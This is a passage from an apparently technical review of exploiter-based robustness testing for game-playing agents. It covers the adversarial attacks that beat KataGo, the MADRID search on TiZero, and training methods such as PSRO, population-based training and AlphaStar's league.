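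Testers should also report the exploiter's access to the agent. With white-box access, the exploiter can read the agent's parameters. With gray-box access, it can run the agent's network on any position but can't inspect the network's internals. With black-box access, it sees only the agent's moves.

The agent's search budget matters because search can correct some of its network's errors, but other settings can matter too. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the Go researchers' website, describes an exploiter that fails if one KataGo setting for passing is changed. The researchers expect that training against the changed version would have produced a different exploiter.

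### A learned best response

Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), extended the idea behind Local Best Response to games other than poker. Their program, ISMCTS-BR, replaces the fixed assumption about future betting with a neural network and a deeper search. Before each move, it repeats the following steps many times:

1. As in Local Best Response, infer from the agent's actions what hidden information it may hold, then draw one possibility at random. In a game like Go, nothing is hidden and this step does nothing.
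2. Play the game forward in simulation. On the exploiter's turns, favor moves that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried. On the agent's turns, draw a move from the agent's own policy.
3. On reaching a new position, ask the network to estimate the final result, and use the answer to update the value of the moves that led there.

The program then picks a move based on how often the search tried each one. After each game, the network learns from what happened. If $z$ is the result, $m$ the search's move frequencies, and $v$ and $p$ the network's predictions of the two, training reduces

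$$(z-v)^2-m^{\mathsf T}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term discourages large network parameters $\theta$.

If the tester can see only the agent's moves, the search can use an imitation of the agent instead. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter but does not invalidate the result, because the exploiter still plays the final games against the real agent.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the program on targets whose exploitability they knew. This is a good way to check whether an exploiter is strong enough for its failures to be evidence that a target is hard to exploit. The table shows results for limit hold'em, in mBB/h. The paper adds the results from the two seats, so the figures here are half the published ones, to match the definition used earlier for the poker bots.

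| Target | Local Best Response | ISMCTS-BR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 1,155 | 1,135 | 1,165 |
| Plays at random | 2,845 | 3,980 | 4,400 |

Local Best Response does slightly better against the bot that always calls, because its assumption about future betting is exactly right for that bot. ISMCTS-BR does much better against random play. It also won at least 95% of the available reward from random players in Leduc poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, the pursuit game Scotland Yard and Connect 4.

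Its worst result was winning 77% of the estimated maximum against a bot that always raises, in a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions. That estimate of the maximum may be too high. All these targets play the same way whatever the situation, so the results are little evidence of how much of a strong agent's weakness the program would find.

Timbers and colleagues also trained ISMCTS-BR against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. Wang and colleagues report that in Go, ISMCTS-BR won 90% of games against AlphaZero's network alone and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 steps of search per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with that much search plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. The 65% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.30. Timbers and colleagues used about 132 of Google's AI chips for each experiment, so a tester with less hardware might have found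 no weakness.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The researchers measure search in visits, each one pass through the search tree. They estimate that without any search, KataGo's network is comparable to a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

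The exploiter used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo. It had gray-box access, so when it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's network. The exploiter started with random parameters and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and then KataGo's search budget was increased.

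The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game while the exploiter's scattered stones still prevented KataGo from scoring most of its territory. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, but human players would normally agree to remove such stones.

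The researchers blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The first exploiter then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The researchers trained another exploiter against the modified program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new exploiter gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could easily prevent this by capturing the small group first, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

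This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games against the modified KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The exploiter used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help. Its training took about 2,223 GPU-days.

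The exploiter beats KataGo but still loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it distinguishes an exploit from ordinary skill. Czarnecki and colleagues' samples suggested that cycles shrink at high skill levels, but this one includes a superhuman program.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the exploiter had never played either program before and was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

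People did better because they could adapt the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the exploiter's games and used it without computer help. He won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

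Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A trained exploiter found them after years of ordinary games against many opponents had not exposed them.

### Defending against a list of known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions taken from the cyclic attack, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Such training closely resembles adding opponents to a suite, and Tseng and colleagues tested whether it protects against opponents outside the suite.

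The defended KataGo never lost to the original exploiter. But after the researchers trained that exploiter further against the defended program, the exploiter won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack. The extra training took only 8% as much computing as training the defended agent. The paper's introduction doesn't give a search budget for the 92%, so the detailed results, most of which appear below, are more informative. The exploiter used 600 visits in every row.

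| Agent | Agent's visits | Exploiter | Exploiter's compute, as share of agent's | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Newer retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% |
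| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Newer retrained cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defense | 512 | Newly trained cyclic | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defense | 4,096 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 42% |

In the gift attack, a different kind of exploit, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This revives a group the exploiter had effectively lost. KataGo's developer added the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack to the training positions, but the researchers still found a new cyclic attack that beat the May 2024 version.

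They then tried a more thorough defense of their own, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained the agent to beat the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the improved agent. The agent played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, each new agent usually beat all the exploiters it had trained against.

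After nine rounds of training against a growing list of exploiters, the final agent was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The researchers trained a new exploiter against it, starting from an early network that did not use the cyclic attack and had played no part in the nine rounds. The new exploiter learned another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the agent.

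The nine rounds also show that an exploiter can fail against an agent that isn't robust. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the agents they had trained to beat, but the ninth-round exploiter beat all of those agents, even at high search budgets. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training.

### What the defenses gained

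The defenses made attacks harder. The newly trained exploiter that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress then stalled. The original exploiter had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at that number of visits. Against the final agent at 65,536 visits, even the ninth-round exploiter won only 42% of games.

By the formula above, a 42% win rate doesn't prove that the program is exploitable. It still reveals a weakness, because a player using such a crude strategy should almost never beat a superhuman program. A tester should therefore also report how well the exploiter plays against ordinary players.

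The nine rounds made the agent weaker in normal play. The undefended KataGo it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Results against exploiters alone would not have shown this.

An exploiter's compute as a share of the agent's depends heavily on what counts as the agent's training. The new exploiter took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the final agent's 28,296. But 21,681 of the agent's GPU-days went into the original KataGo, and counting only the 6,615 spent on the nine rounds raises the share to about 21%. The share also depends on the estimate of the agent's compute. Wang and colleagues put the original cyclic exploiter's share at 14%, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they had a higher estimate for KataGo. Reporting the GPU-days as well as the share avoids this ambiguity.

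### A different network, and the self-play hypothesis

KataGo and the other programs that people had attacked probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks may learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

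The new program reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic exploiter won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after the exploiter was trained further, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

This attack took a lot of compute relative to its target. Training the exploiter took 2,632 GPU-days in total, compared with 563 for the transformer program. Even without the original exploiter's training, it took about 409. The result is good evidence about the type of network but gives little indication of how much compute someone would need to exploit a transformer that had trained as long as KataGo.

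Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An agent that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may explore too little. Both sides can then settle on the same faulty method of judging groups, and nothing in training pushes either side to play the moves that would expose it. This would explain why programs from different teams share the weakness. But none of the experiments replaced self-play with another training method, and the researchers acknowledge that deep learning more generally could be the cause.

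A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' forum post about the work, offered another explanation: the newer attacks may delay the damage by too many moves for the network to predict it. That fits the attacks that stop working when the agent searches further, but it is less convincing for the original attack, which still won 72% of games at ten million visits.

The newest official KataGo network in Tseng and colleagues' tests is from May 2024, and the 56% win rate applies to that network. KataGo has since gained support for transformer networks, and the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) changed some of its evaluations of small-board openings. Neither change shows whether the cyclic weakness remains, so a tester would have to train an exploiter against a current network to find out.

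### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Researchers can also use exploiters to compare training methods. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) used five methods to train agents to play Street Fighter II and took the highest-rated agents from each. They froze each of these agents and trained an exploiter against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until the exploiter stopped improving. For comparison, they did the same with an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

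The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen.

| Training method | Training steps, millions | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, at different learning speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
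| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

Fictitious self-play trains an agent against a mixture of past agents. PSRO repeatedly adds an approximate best response to a mixture of the agents found so far, and league training uses a larger pool that includes its own exploiters.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as league training and PSRO can help make agents more robust. Comparison with the agent that faced only the built-in opponent gives some support for this, especially on the right side. On the left, the differences are small, and the margins of error reach five percentage points.

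The results do not show that league methods are more robust than simpler ones. Averaged over both sides, the exploiter won 94% of games against the league agents and 93.5% against the two independent learners, which had trained for about a fourteenth as many steps. League training produced much higher Elo ratings, but these did not predict exploitability. The experiment also used only three random seeds.

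Nearly all the exploiter's win rates are close to 100%, which makes it hard to tell the methods apart. Reporting how much training the exploiter needed to reach 50% and 90% might reveal differences, since it could need ten times as much training against one agent as against another and still end with the same win rate.

Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks, although the agents did defend against some human attacks. The researchers conclude that existing methods struggle to produce unexploitable agents in this game, and their results support this conclusion more clearly.

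### Searching for losing positions

An exploiter usually has to win from the normal start of a game. Another approach is to search for situations in which the agent plays badly. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) built a system called MADRID to do this. They tested it on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football (soccer).

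MADRID does not train a new player. It uses 51 existing ones, namely 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots. It looks for positions in which one of these reference players would do better than TiZero:

1. Divide the field into 160 squares and, for each reference player, create random starting positions for the ball and players.
2. Choose a stored position and move the ball and players slightly.
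3. From the new position, have the reference player face TiZero, then have TiZero face itself.
4. Store the position if the reference player's advantage is larger than in the current entry for the same square and reference player.

Each game lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and ends early if somebody scores. Write $V(A,B)$ for the result when team $A$ plays team $B$, with 1 if $A$ scores, −1 if $B$ scores and 0 if nobody does. For a reference player $R$ and TiZero $T$, the advantage is

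$$V(R,T)-V(T,T).$$

Subtracting TiZero's result against itself filters out positions that are easy for the attacking team. If an open goal lets both $R$ and $T$ score, the difference is zero. A positive difference means that $R$ can do better than TiZero from that position. An ideal player might do better still, so $R$'s true advantage is a lower bound on TiZero's error.

From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference players on average. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker player did better than TiZero. The reference player scored in about 70% of them.

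In these games, TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and could fail to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. Watching the games would help a developer decide what to fix, because it shows specific mistakes that a win rate does not.

The measured advantages are probably too high, because MADRID averages only four games per estimate and keeps the best of many estimates. Replaying the stored positions many times would correct this. The recurring mistakes in the recorded games are stronger evidence than the exact scores.

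### Whether the opponents need to be realistic

Critics can object that nobody would normally play like these exploiters. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to show how an agent does on average against ordinary players. KataGo, for example, could lose nearly every game to one strange opponent and still beat almost everyone who plays against it.

Even then, the population that opponents are drawn from can change. A random Go player was very unlikely to use the attack before it became public, but afterwards anyone could learn it from published games. A claim about performance against a population should therefore specify whether the opponents can study the agent or learn from people who have.

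The objection fails against a worst-case claim because such a claim covers every legal strategy, however odd. The Go exploiters could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack that added two chosen moves to the board before KataGo continued play. A real opponent cannot force KataGo to make a particular move, so that attack does not show anyone could beat it in a normal game.

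The difficulty of training an exploiter is also a weak defense. Finding the cyclic attack took thousands of GPU-days and access to KataGo's network, but using it took neither. Human players used it to beat programs whose networks they had never queried. An exploit found in a public program can therefore threaten a private one.

The objection is stronger for MADRID, because its search can place the players anywhere. Wang made a similar point in an online discussion of Golaxy and FineArt, two Chinese Go programs that misjudged positions containing rings, noting that these misjudgments do not prove an opponent could bring about such positions from the start of a game. MADRID's results show that TiZero makes mistakes in certain situations. To show that an opponent could use those mistakes to win a full match, a tester would have to train an opponent that reaches those situations from kickoff.

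## How self-play, population-based training and leagues produce opponents

Most of the exploiters described so far trained against a finished agent. Developers can also generate opponents during training, so that the agent can correct the weaknesses the opponents expose. The methods differ mainly in which opponents each learner faces. This matters because training doesn't penalize a weakness that none of those opponents exploits.

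### Self-play and fictitious self-play

In plain self-play, an agent plays its own current version and learns from the results. Nobody has to write or collect opponents, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so neither side wins every game. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main AlphaStar paper, that self-play can cycle indefinitely through strategies that beat one another without making progress.

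DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the same work, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, later to scissors, and eventually back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, which looks like progress, but the agent keeps forgetting how to beat older versions.

Fictitious self-play deals with forgetting by saving frozen copies of the agent and training against all of them, each with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture of past strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new agent is a best response to it.

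Suppose the pool starts with one rock player, and each new agent is an exact best response to the whole pool. If two moves are equally good, the new agent plays the one that the last agent did not. The first two agents to join play paper, the next three play scissors, and the nine after that play rock three times, then paper three times, then scissors three times. Of the 15 players now in the pool, four play rock, five play paper and six play scissors. The best response to this mixture wins only 1/15 of a point per round on average.

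The pool as a whole is therefore close to equilibrium, but its newest member always plays scissors and loses every round to rock. The convergence result applies to the mixture and does not limit how exploitable the latest agent is. To benefit from the result, a player has to draw a strategy from the whole pool or learn to imitate the pool's average play.

Equal sampling also wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats, and it rewards the agent little for fixing a rare weakness. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 frozen players but only 30% against one other. That player gets 1% of the training games, so raising the agent's win rate against it to 95% would lift the average by only 0.65 percentage points. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

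### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which choose the training mixture by solving a payoff matrix. A policy is a strategy in the form of a program or network, and an oracle is any procedure that supplies a new one. They wanted policies that generalize, because agents that had learned together often did badly with agents from other training runs. The method works as follows:

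1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play every pairing of policies and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
3. Solve the matrix. The solution gives each player a probability for each of their policies, for example the Nash equilibrium of the matrix.
4. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from the other player's solution.
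5. Add the new policies to the matrix, play the missing pairings and return to step 3.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The solution is rock, and the best response is paper, so the procedure adds paper. In the matrix of rock and paper, the solution is to play paper every time, so the procedure adds scissors. With all three moves in the matrix, the solution plays each one third of the time. No new policy can gain anything against it, so the procedure stops.

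PSRO needed far fewer policies than fictitious self-play, but it still had to find every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues note that this is the worst case, and it happens here because the only equilibrium uses all three moves. In larger games, researchers hope a small set of policies is enough.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that use a different mixture in step 4:

| Opponents for the new policy | Method |
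|---|---|
| The other player's current policy, which is still learning | Independent learning |
| Only the newest frozen policy | Iterated best response |
| All earlier policies, with equal probability | Fictitious play |
| The Nash equilibrium of the matrix | Double oracle |

### What PSRO needs to converge

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the conditions for convergence when step 3 uses a Nash equilibrium. The game must be finite, and training must have some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. PSRO then reaches an equilibrium of the full game if it runs for enough rounds. In games with many moves, double oracle can need exponentially many rounds.

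Stopping early is risky because the solution's exploitability can rise from one round to the next, and in the worst case it keeps rising until the last round. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the first two solutions were both as exploitable as possible. A variant called anytime PSRO avoids these rises in two-player zero-sum games by training against the least exploitable mixture of the policies found so far.

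Developers usually stop when new policies no longer beat the current solution. As in any test with a trained exploiter, failing to find a policy that wins doesn't prove that none exists. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a suitably modest description of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

A solution can also be too narrow to train against, because equilibrium policies may never enter some parts of the game, and a policy that trains only against them gets no practice there. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give each of the $n$ policies at least $\gamma/n$ of the training games. With ten policies and $\gamma=0.4$, each gets at least 4% of the games.

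In Leduc poker tests with a faster version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, a $\gamma$ of 0.4 worked best for reducing exploitability, but 0.1 worked best for beating a fixed opponent. A developer who tunes $\gamma$ against a fixed opponent would therefore pick a value that leaves the agent more exploitable.

In the same experiments, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of its past play. PSRO won more from three fixed opponents, one of which played at random, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. They suggest this is because PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a hand, while the averaged network can mix its actions more accurately later in the hand.

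Researchers are still developing the method. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a new variant, and Hennes and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in step 4 with a language model that writes each policy as code.

### Population-based training

Population-based training was designed for a different problem. Learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to a network), and the best values may change during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, tune these settings while many networks train in parallel. One version works like this:

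1. Train each network for a while with its own settings.
2. Measure how well each one performs.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, then continue training.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the third step "exploit", but it is unrelated to exploiters. The procedure does not require an opponent, and they also used it to train networks for translation and image generation.

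The score in step 2 decides which networks survive, so it has the same bias as a test suite that a researcher uses to choose an agent. In the translation experiment, the method raised the score by 0.52 points on the text that guided the copying, but by only 0.35 on separate test text.

The procedure is also greedy in that it favors whichever network is ahead now. A setting that brings quick gains can therefore take over before a slower but better one catches up. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this can leave the final networks worse than those trained with a good hand-tuned schedule. Small populations make the problem worse. Jaderberg and colleagues got more variable and sometimes poorer results with ten or fewer networks, but consistent improvements with 20 to 40.

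### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to agents that play each other at a version of Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flags, usually on a map neither team has seen before.

They trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the system picked one agent $A$ at random, then drew three others from the population. If $x$ is the estimated probability that $A$ beats another agent, that agent's chance of being drawn was proportional to

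$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\tfrac16.$$

The system was about three times as likely to draw an evenly matched agent as one that $A$ would beat 75% of the time, and about 38 times as likely as one that $A$ would beat 95% of the time. It then split the four agents into teams at random, so each agent played with varied teammates as well as against varied opponents.

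Alongside these games, population-based training adjusted settings such as the learning rate, and how much reward each agent received for 13 events, including picking up a flag. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network, settings and rewards, with occasional random changes of 20%.

All opponents came from the current population, with no frozen copies of earlier agents. If all 30 agents stopped using a strategy, none would get any more practice against it. Copying between agents also makes them more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

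The agents won more often than strong human players on new maps. In a separate test, two professional game testers had time to study a fixed pair of agents on a single complex map that had been kept out of training. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes and planned flag captures that avoided them. When the map changed every game, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

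Population-based training determines which weights and settings to keep, while league training determines whom each agent plays. They are easy to confuse because both involve many agents. Developers can use both, as in the Capture the Flag system, which had weak agents copy strong ones and used a rule to choose opponents. Some researchers use "population-based training" more loosely. Bighashdel and colleagues, for example, call PSRO a variant of it because PSRO keeps a population of strategies, although standard PSRO has no such copying step.

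### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players choose one of three races, called Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players, using a collection of 971,000 recorded games. These networks were the starting point for 12 agents, which then trained at the same time and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents three different roles:

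| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% selected frozen players | Current main agents and their frozen copies | All frozen players |
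| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every frozen player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | 25% of the time after a copy |

At the reported training speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use after training, and the rest of the league exists to improve them.

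To guard against forgetting, a main agent plays 15% of its games against past main exploiters and older copies of the main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, those games become self-play.

A newly reset main exploiter would learn little from losing every game to a main agent that has trained for much longer. It therefore also plays frozen copies of the main agents, half of the time and when its chance of winning is below 20%, so that it can progress from weaker opponents to stronger ones. Resetting it afterwards encourages it to look for a different weakness instead of refining the one it has found.

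An exploiter can be valuable even if it loses to most of the league, as long as it beats a main agent, because the main agent then has to learn to stop it. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

The league's search is limited, however, because all the agents start by imitating people, and training penalizes them when their choices differ from those of the imitation network. DeepMind considered human knowledge essential because an agent exploring at random would have almost no chance of finding a successful strategy in such a complex game. But this reliance on human play also makes the exploiters less likely to find a weakness that only a very unusual strategy would expose.

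### Choosing the most useful opponents

When an agent plays frozen opponents, the league uses prioritized fictitious self-play. Agent $A$ meets frozen player $B$, from a set of candidates $\mathcal C$, with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal C}f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}.$$

The function $f$ turns a win rate $x$ into a weight. The default is the "hard" weighting,

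$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p,$$

which favors opponents that often beat the agent. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones. The alternative favors even matches:

$$f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x).$$

Suppose there are three candidates, which the agent beats 95%, 70% and 30% of the time. With $p=2$, their hard weights are $0.05^2=0.0025$, $0.3^2=0.09$ and $0.7^2=0.49$. Dividing each by the total of 0.5825 gives its share of the games:

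| Agent's win rate | Equal sampling | Hard weighting, $p=2$ | Even-match weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 84.1% | 45% |

The even-match weighting treats the last two opponents alike because 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%. It gives no games to an opponent that always wins, while the hard weighting gives that opponent the most. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the even-match weighting to avoid spending most of their games losing to much stronger players.

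In the earlier example of 100 frozen players, equal sampling gave 1% of the games to the one opponent the agent does badly against. Squared hard weighting gives that opponent about 66%. As the agent improves against it, more games go to the other opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximizes the average. If we treat the league as an opponent suite, the hard weighting pushes the agent towards a better $W_S$ and equal sampling pushes it towards a better $A_S$. Neither score bounds the agent's exploitability. The convergence result for fictitious self-play doesn't bound it either, because that result assumes equal sampling and exact best responses.

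### Giving exploiters a plan

As training went on, AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw a similar decline in their own reimplementation of AlphaStar. They suggested that the main agent becomes too strong for an exploiter to find a winning strategy by searching freely from a network that imitates people. Both explanations could be partly right, and they can't be told apart by the exploiters' win rate alone.

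Huang and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, narrows the search by giving most exploiters a particular plan to follow. They grouped the strategies in about 121,000 recorded human games and selected 193 plans, each of which includes the first 20 units and buildings to make. An exploiter keeps its plan until its next reset. At each reset, the system chooses one of three types:

- Half of the time, it creates an explorative exploiter. This starts from the imitation network and gets a plan that the main agent carries out poorly. Its purpose is to find strategies that the league has neglected.
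- In 30% of cases, it creates an exploitative exploiter. This starts from the latest main agent and gets one of the plans with which the main agent wins most often. It can then refine details such as the control of individual units.
- In the remaining 20%, it creates an ordinary exploiter with no plan, as in AlphaStar.

Unfamiliar plans are hard for an agent to follow. AlphaStar rewards an agent for how closely its whole sequence of units and buildings matches the target, so the agent can score well by making the common units and skipping the building the plan depends on. ROA-Star instead rewards an explorative exploiter for each correct item until its first mistake, and a separate training term pushes it towards the item it should have made.

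Huang and colleagues tested this on six neglected plans. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to complete any of them. With the new training, an exploiter that made every earlier item in a plan correctly also made the last one 50% to 80% of the time.

ROA-Star also trains its agents to scout. A separate network predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and an agent earns a reward when new observations improve that prediction. This helps the main agent respond to the opponent's plan, even one it has rarely met.

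### The cost of a league and the meaning of its ratings

AlphaStar's 12 agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips, and created almost 900 frozen players. A complete payoff matrix for that many players has about 400,000 pairings, and the system had to keep updating its payoff estimates to decide whom each agent should play. ROA-Star was smaller, with four agents, one race and one map. It trained for 50 days, with 64 GPUs for each agent, and produced 768 frozen players.

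The opponents are less varied than you would expect from these numbers. AlphaStar's frozen players all came from 12 agents, which started from three imitation networks. Many are successive copies of the same agent, saved about 11 hours of training apart.

A newly frozen league exploiter is the closest thing to a new opponent inside the league. The main agents have not played it, so their first games against it can reveal a weakness that did not show up in training. It then becomes a training opponent like the others, and the hard weighting gives it extra games if it often wins.

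Vinyals and colleagues tracked the league's progress with an internal Elo rating, calculated from each player's results against the entire league and one of the game's built-in bots. Nearly all of those opponents are also a main agent's training opponents, and it trains most against the ones that still beat it. A rising rating is therefore evidence that the agent is getting better at beating the league. By itself, it isn't evidence that the agent would beat opponents it wasn't rated against, since the agent could reach the top of the league with a serious weakness that none of the exploiters had found.

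## What league training has been shown to improve

Researchers can test whether skill learned in a league generalizes beyond its members by playing the agents against outside opponents or retraining them with parts of the league removed. DeepMind did both with AlphaStar. Later studies ran similar tests in StarCraft, a card game and drone flight, but most used only one or two training runs per method.

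### AlphaStar with parts of the league removed

Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map, with one race (Protoss), for up to 10 billion steps. They then rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents, on an Elo scale where a player that never acts scores zero:

| Agents in the league | Main agents' rating |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 |
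| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1824 |

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating by 284 points. An agent with that lead would win about 76% of games, according to the normal-curve version of the paper's rating formula.

Of the 57 test opponents, 40 came from the full AlphaStar league (its first 20 Protoss main agents and first 20 Protoss league exploiters), and the other 17 follow strategies that DeepMind picked by hand. None came from the smaller leagues. Over a third of the test opponents are league exploiters, so some of the last 131 points could come from practice against that kind of opponent. The first 153 points are harder to explain this way, because the test set contains no main exploiters. The paper does not give a separate rating against the 17 hand-picked strategies, which would have been more informative.

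The published figure gives one rating per league, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The larger leagues also had more agents learning at once. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent, the larger leagues used more computing in total, which could account for some of the gain.

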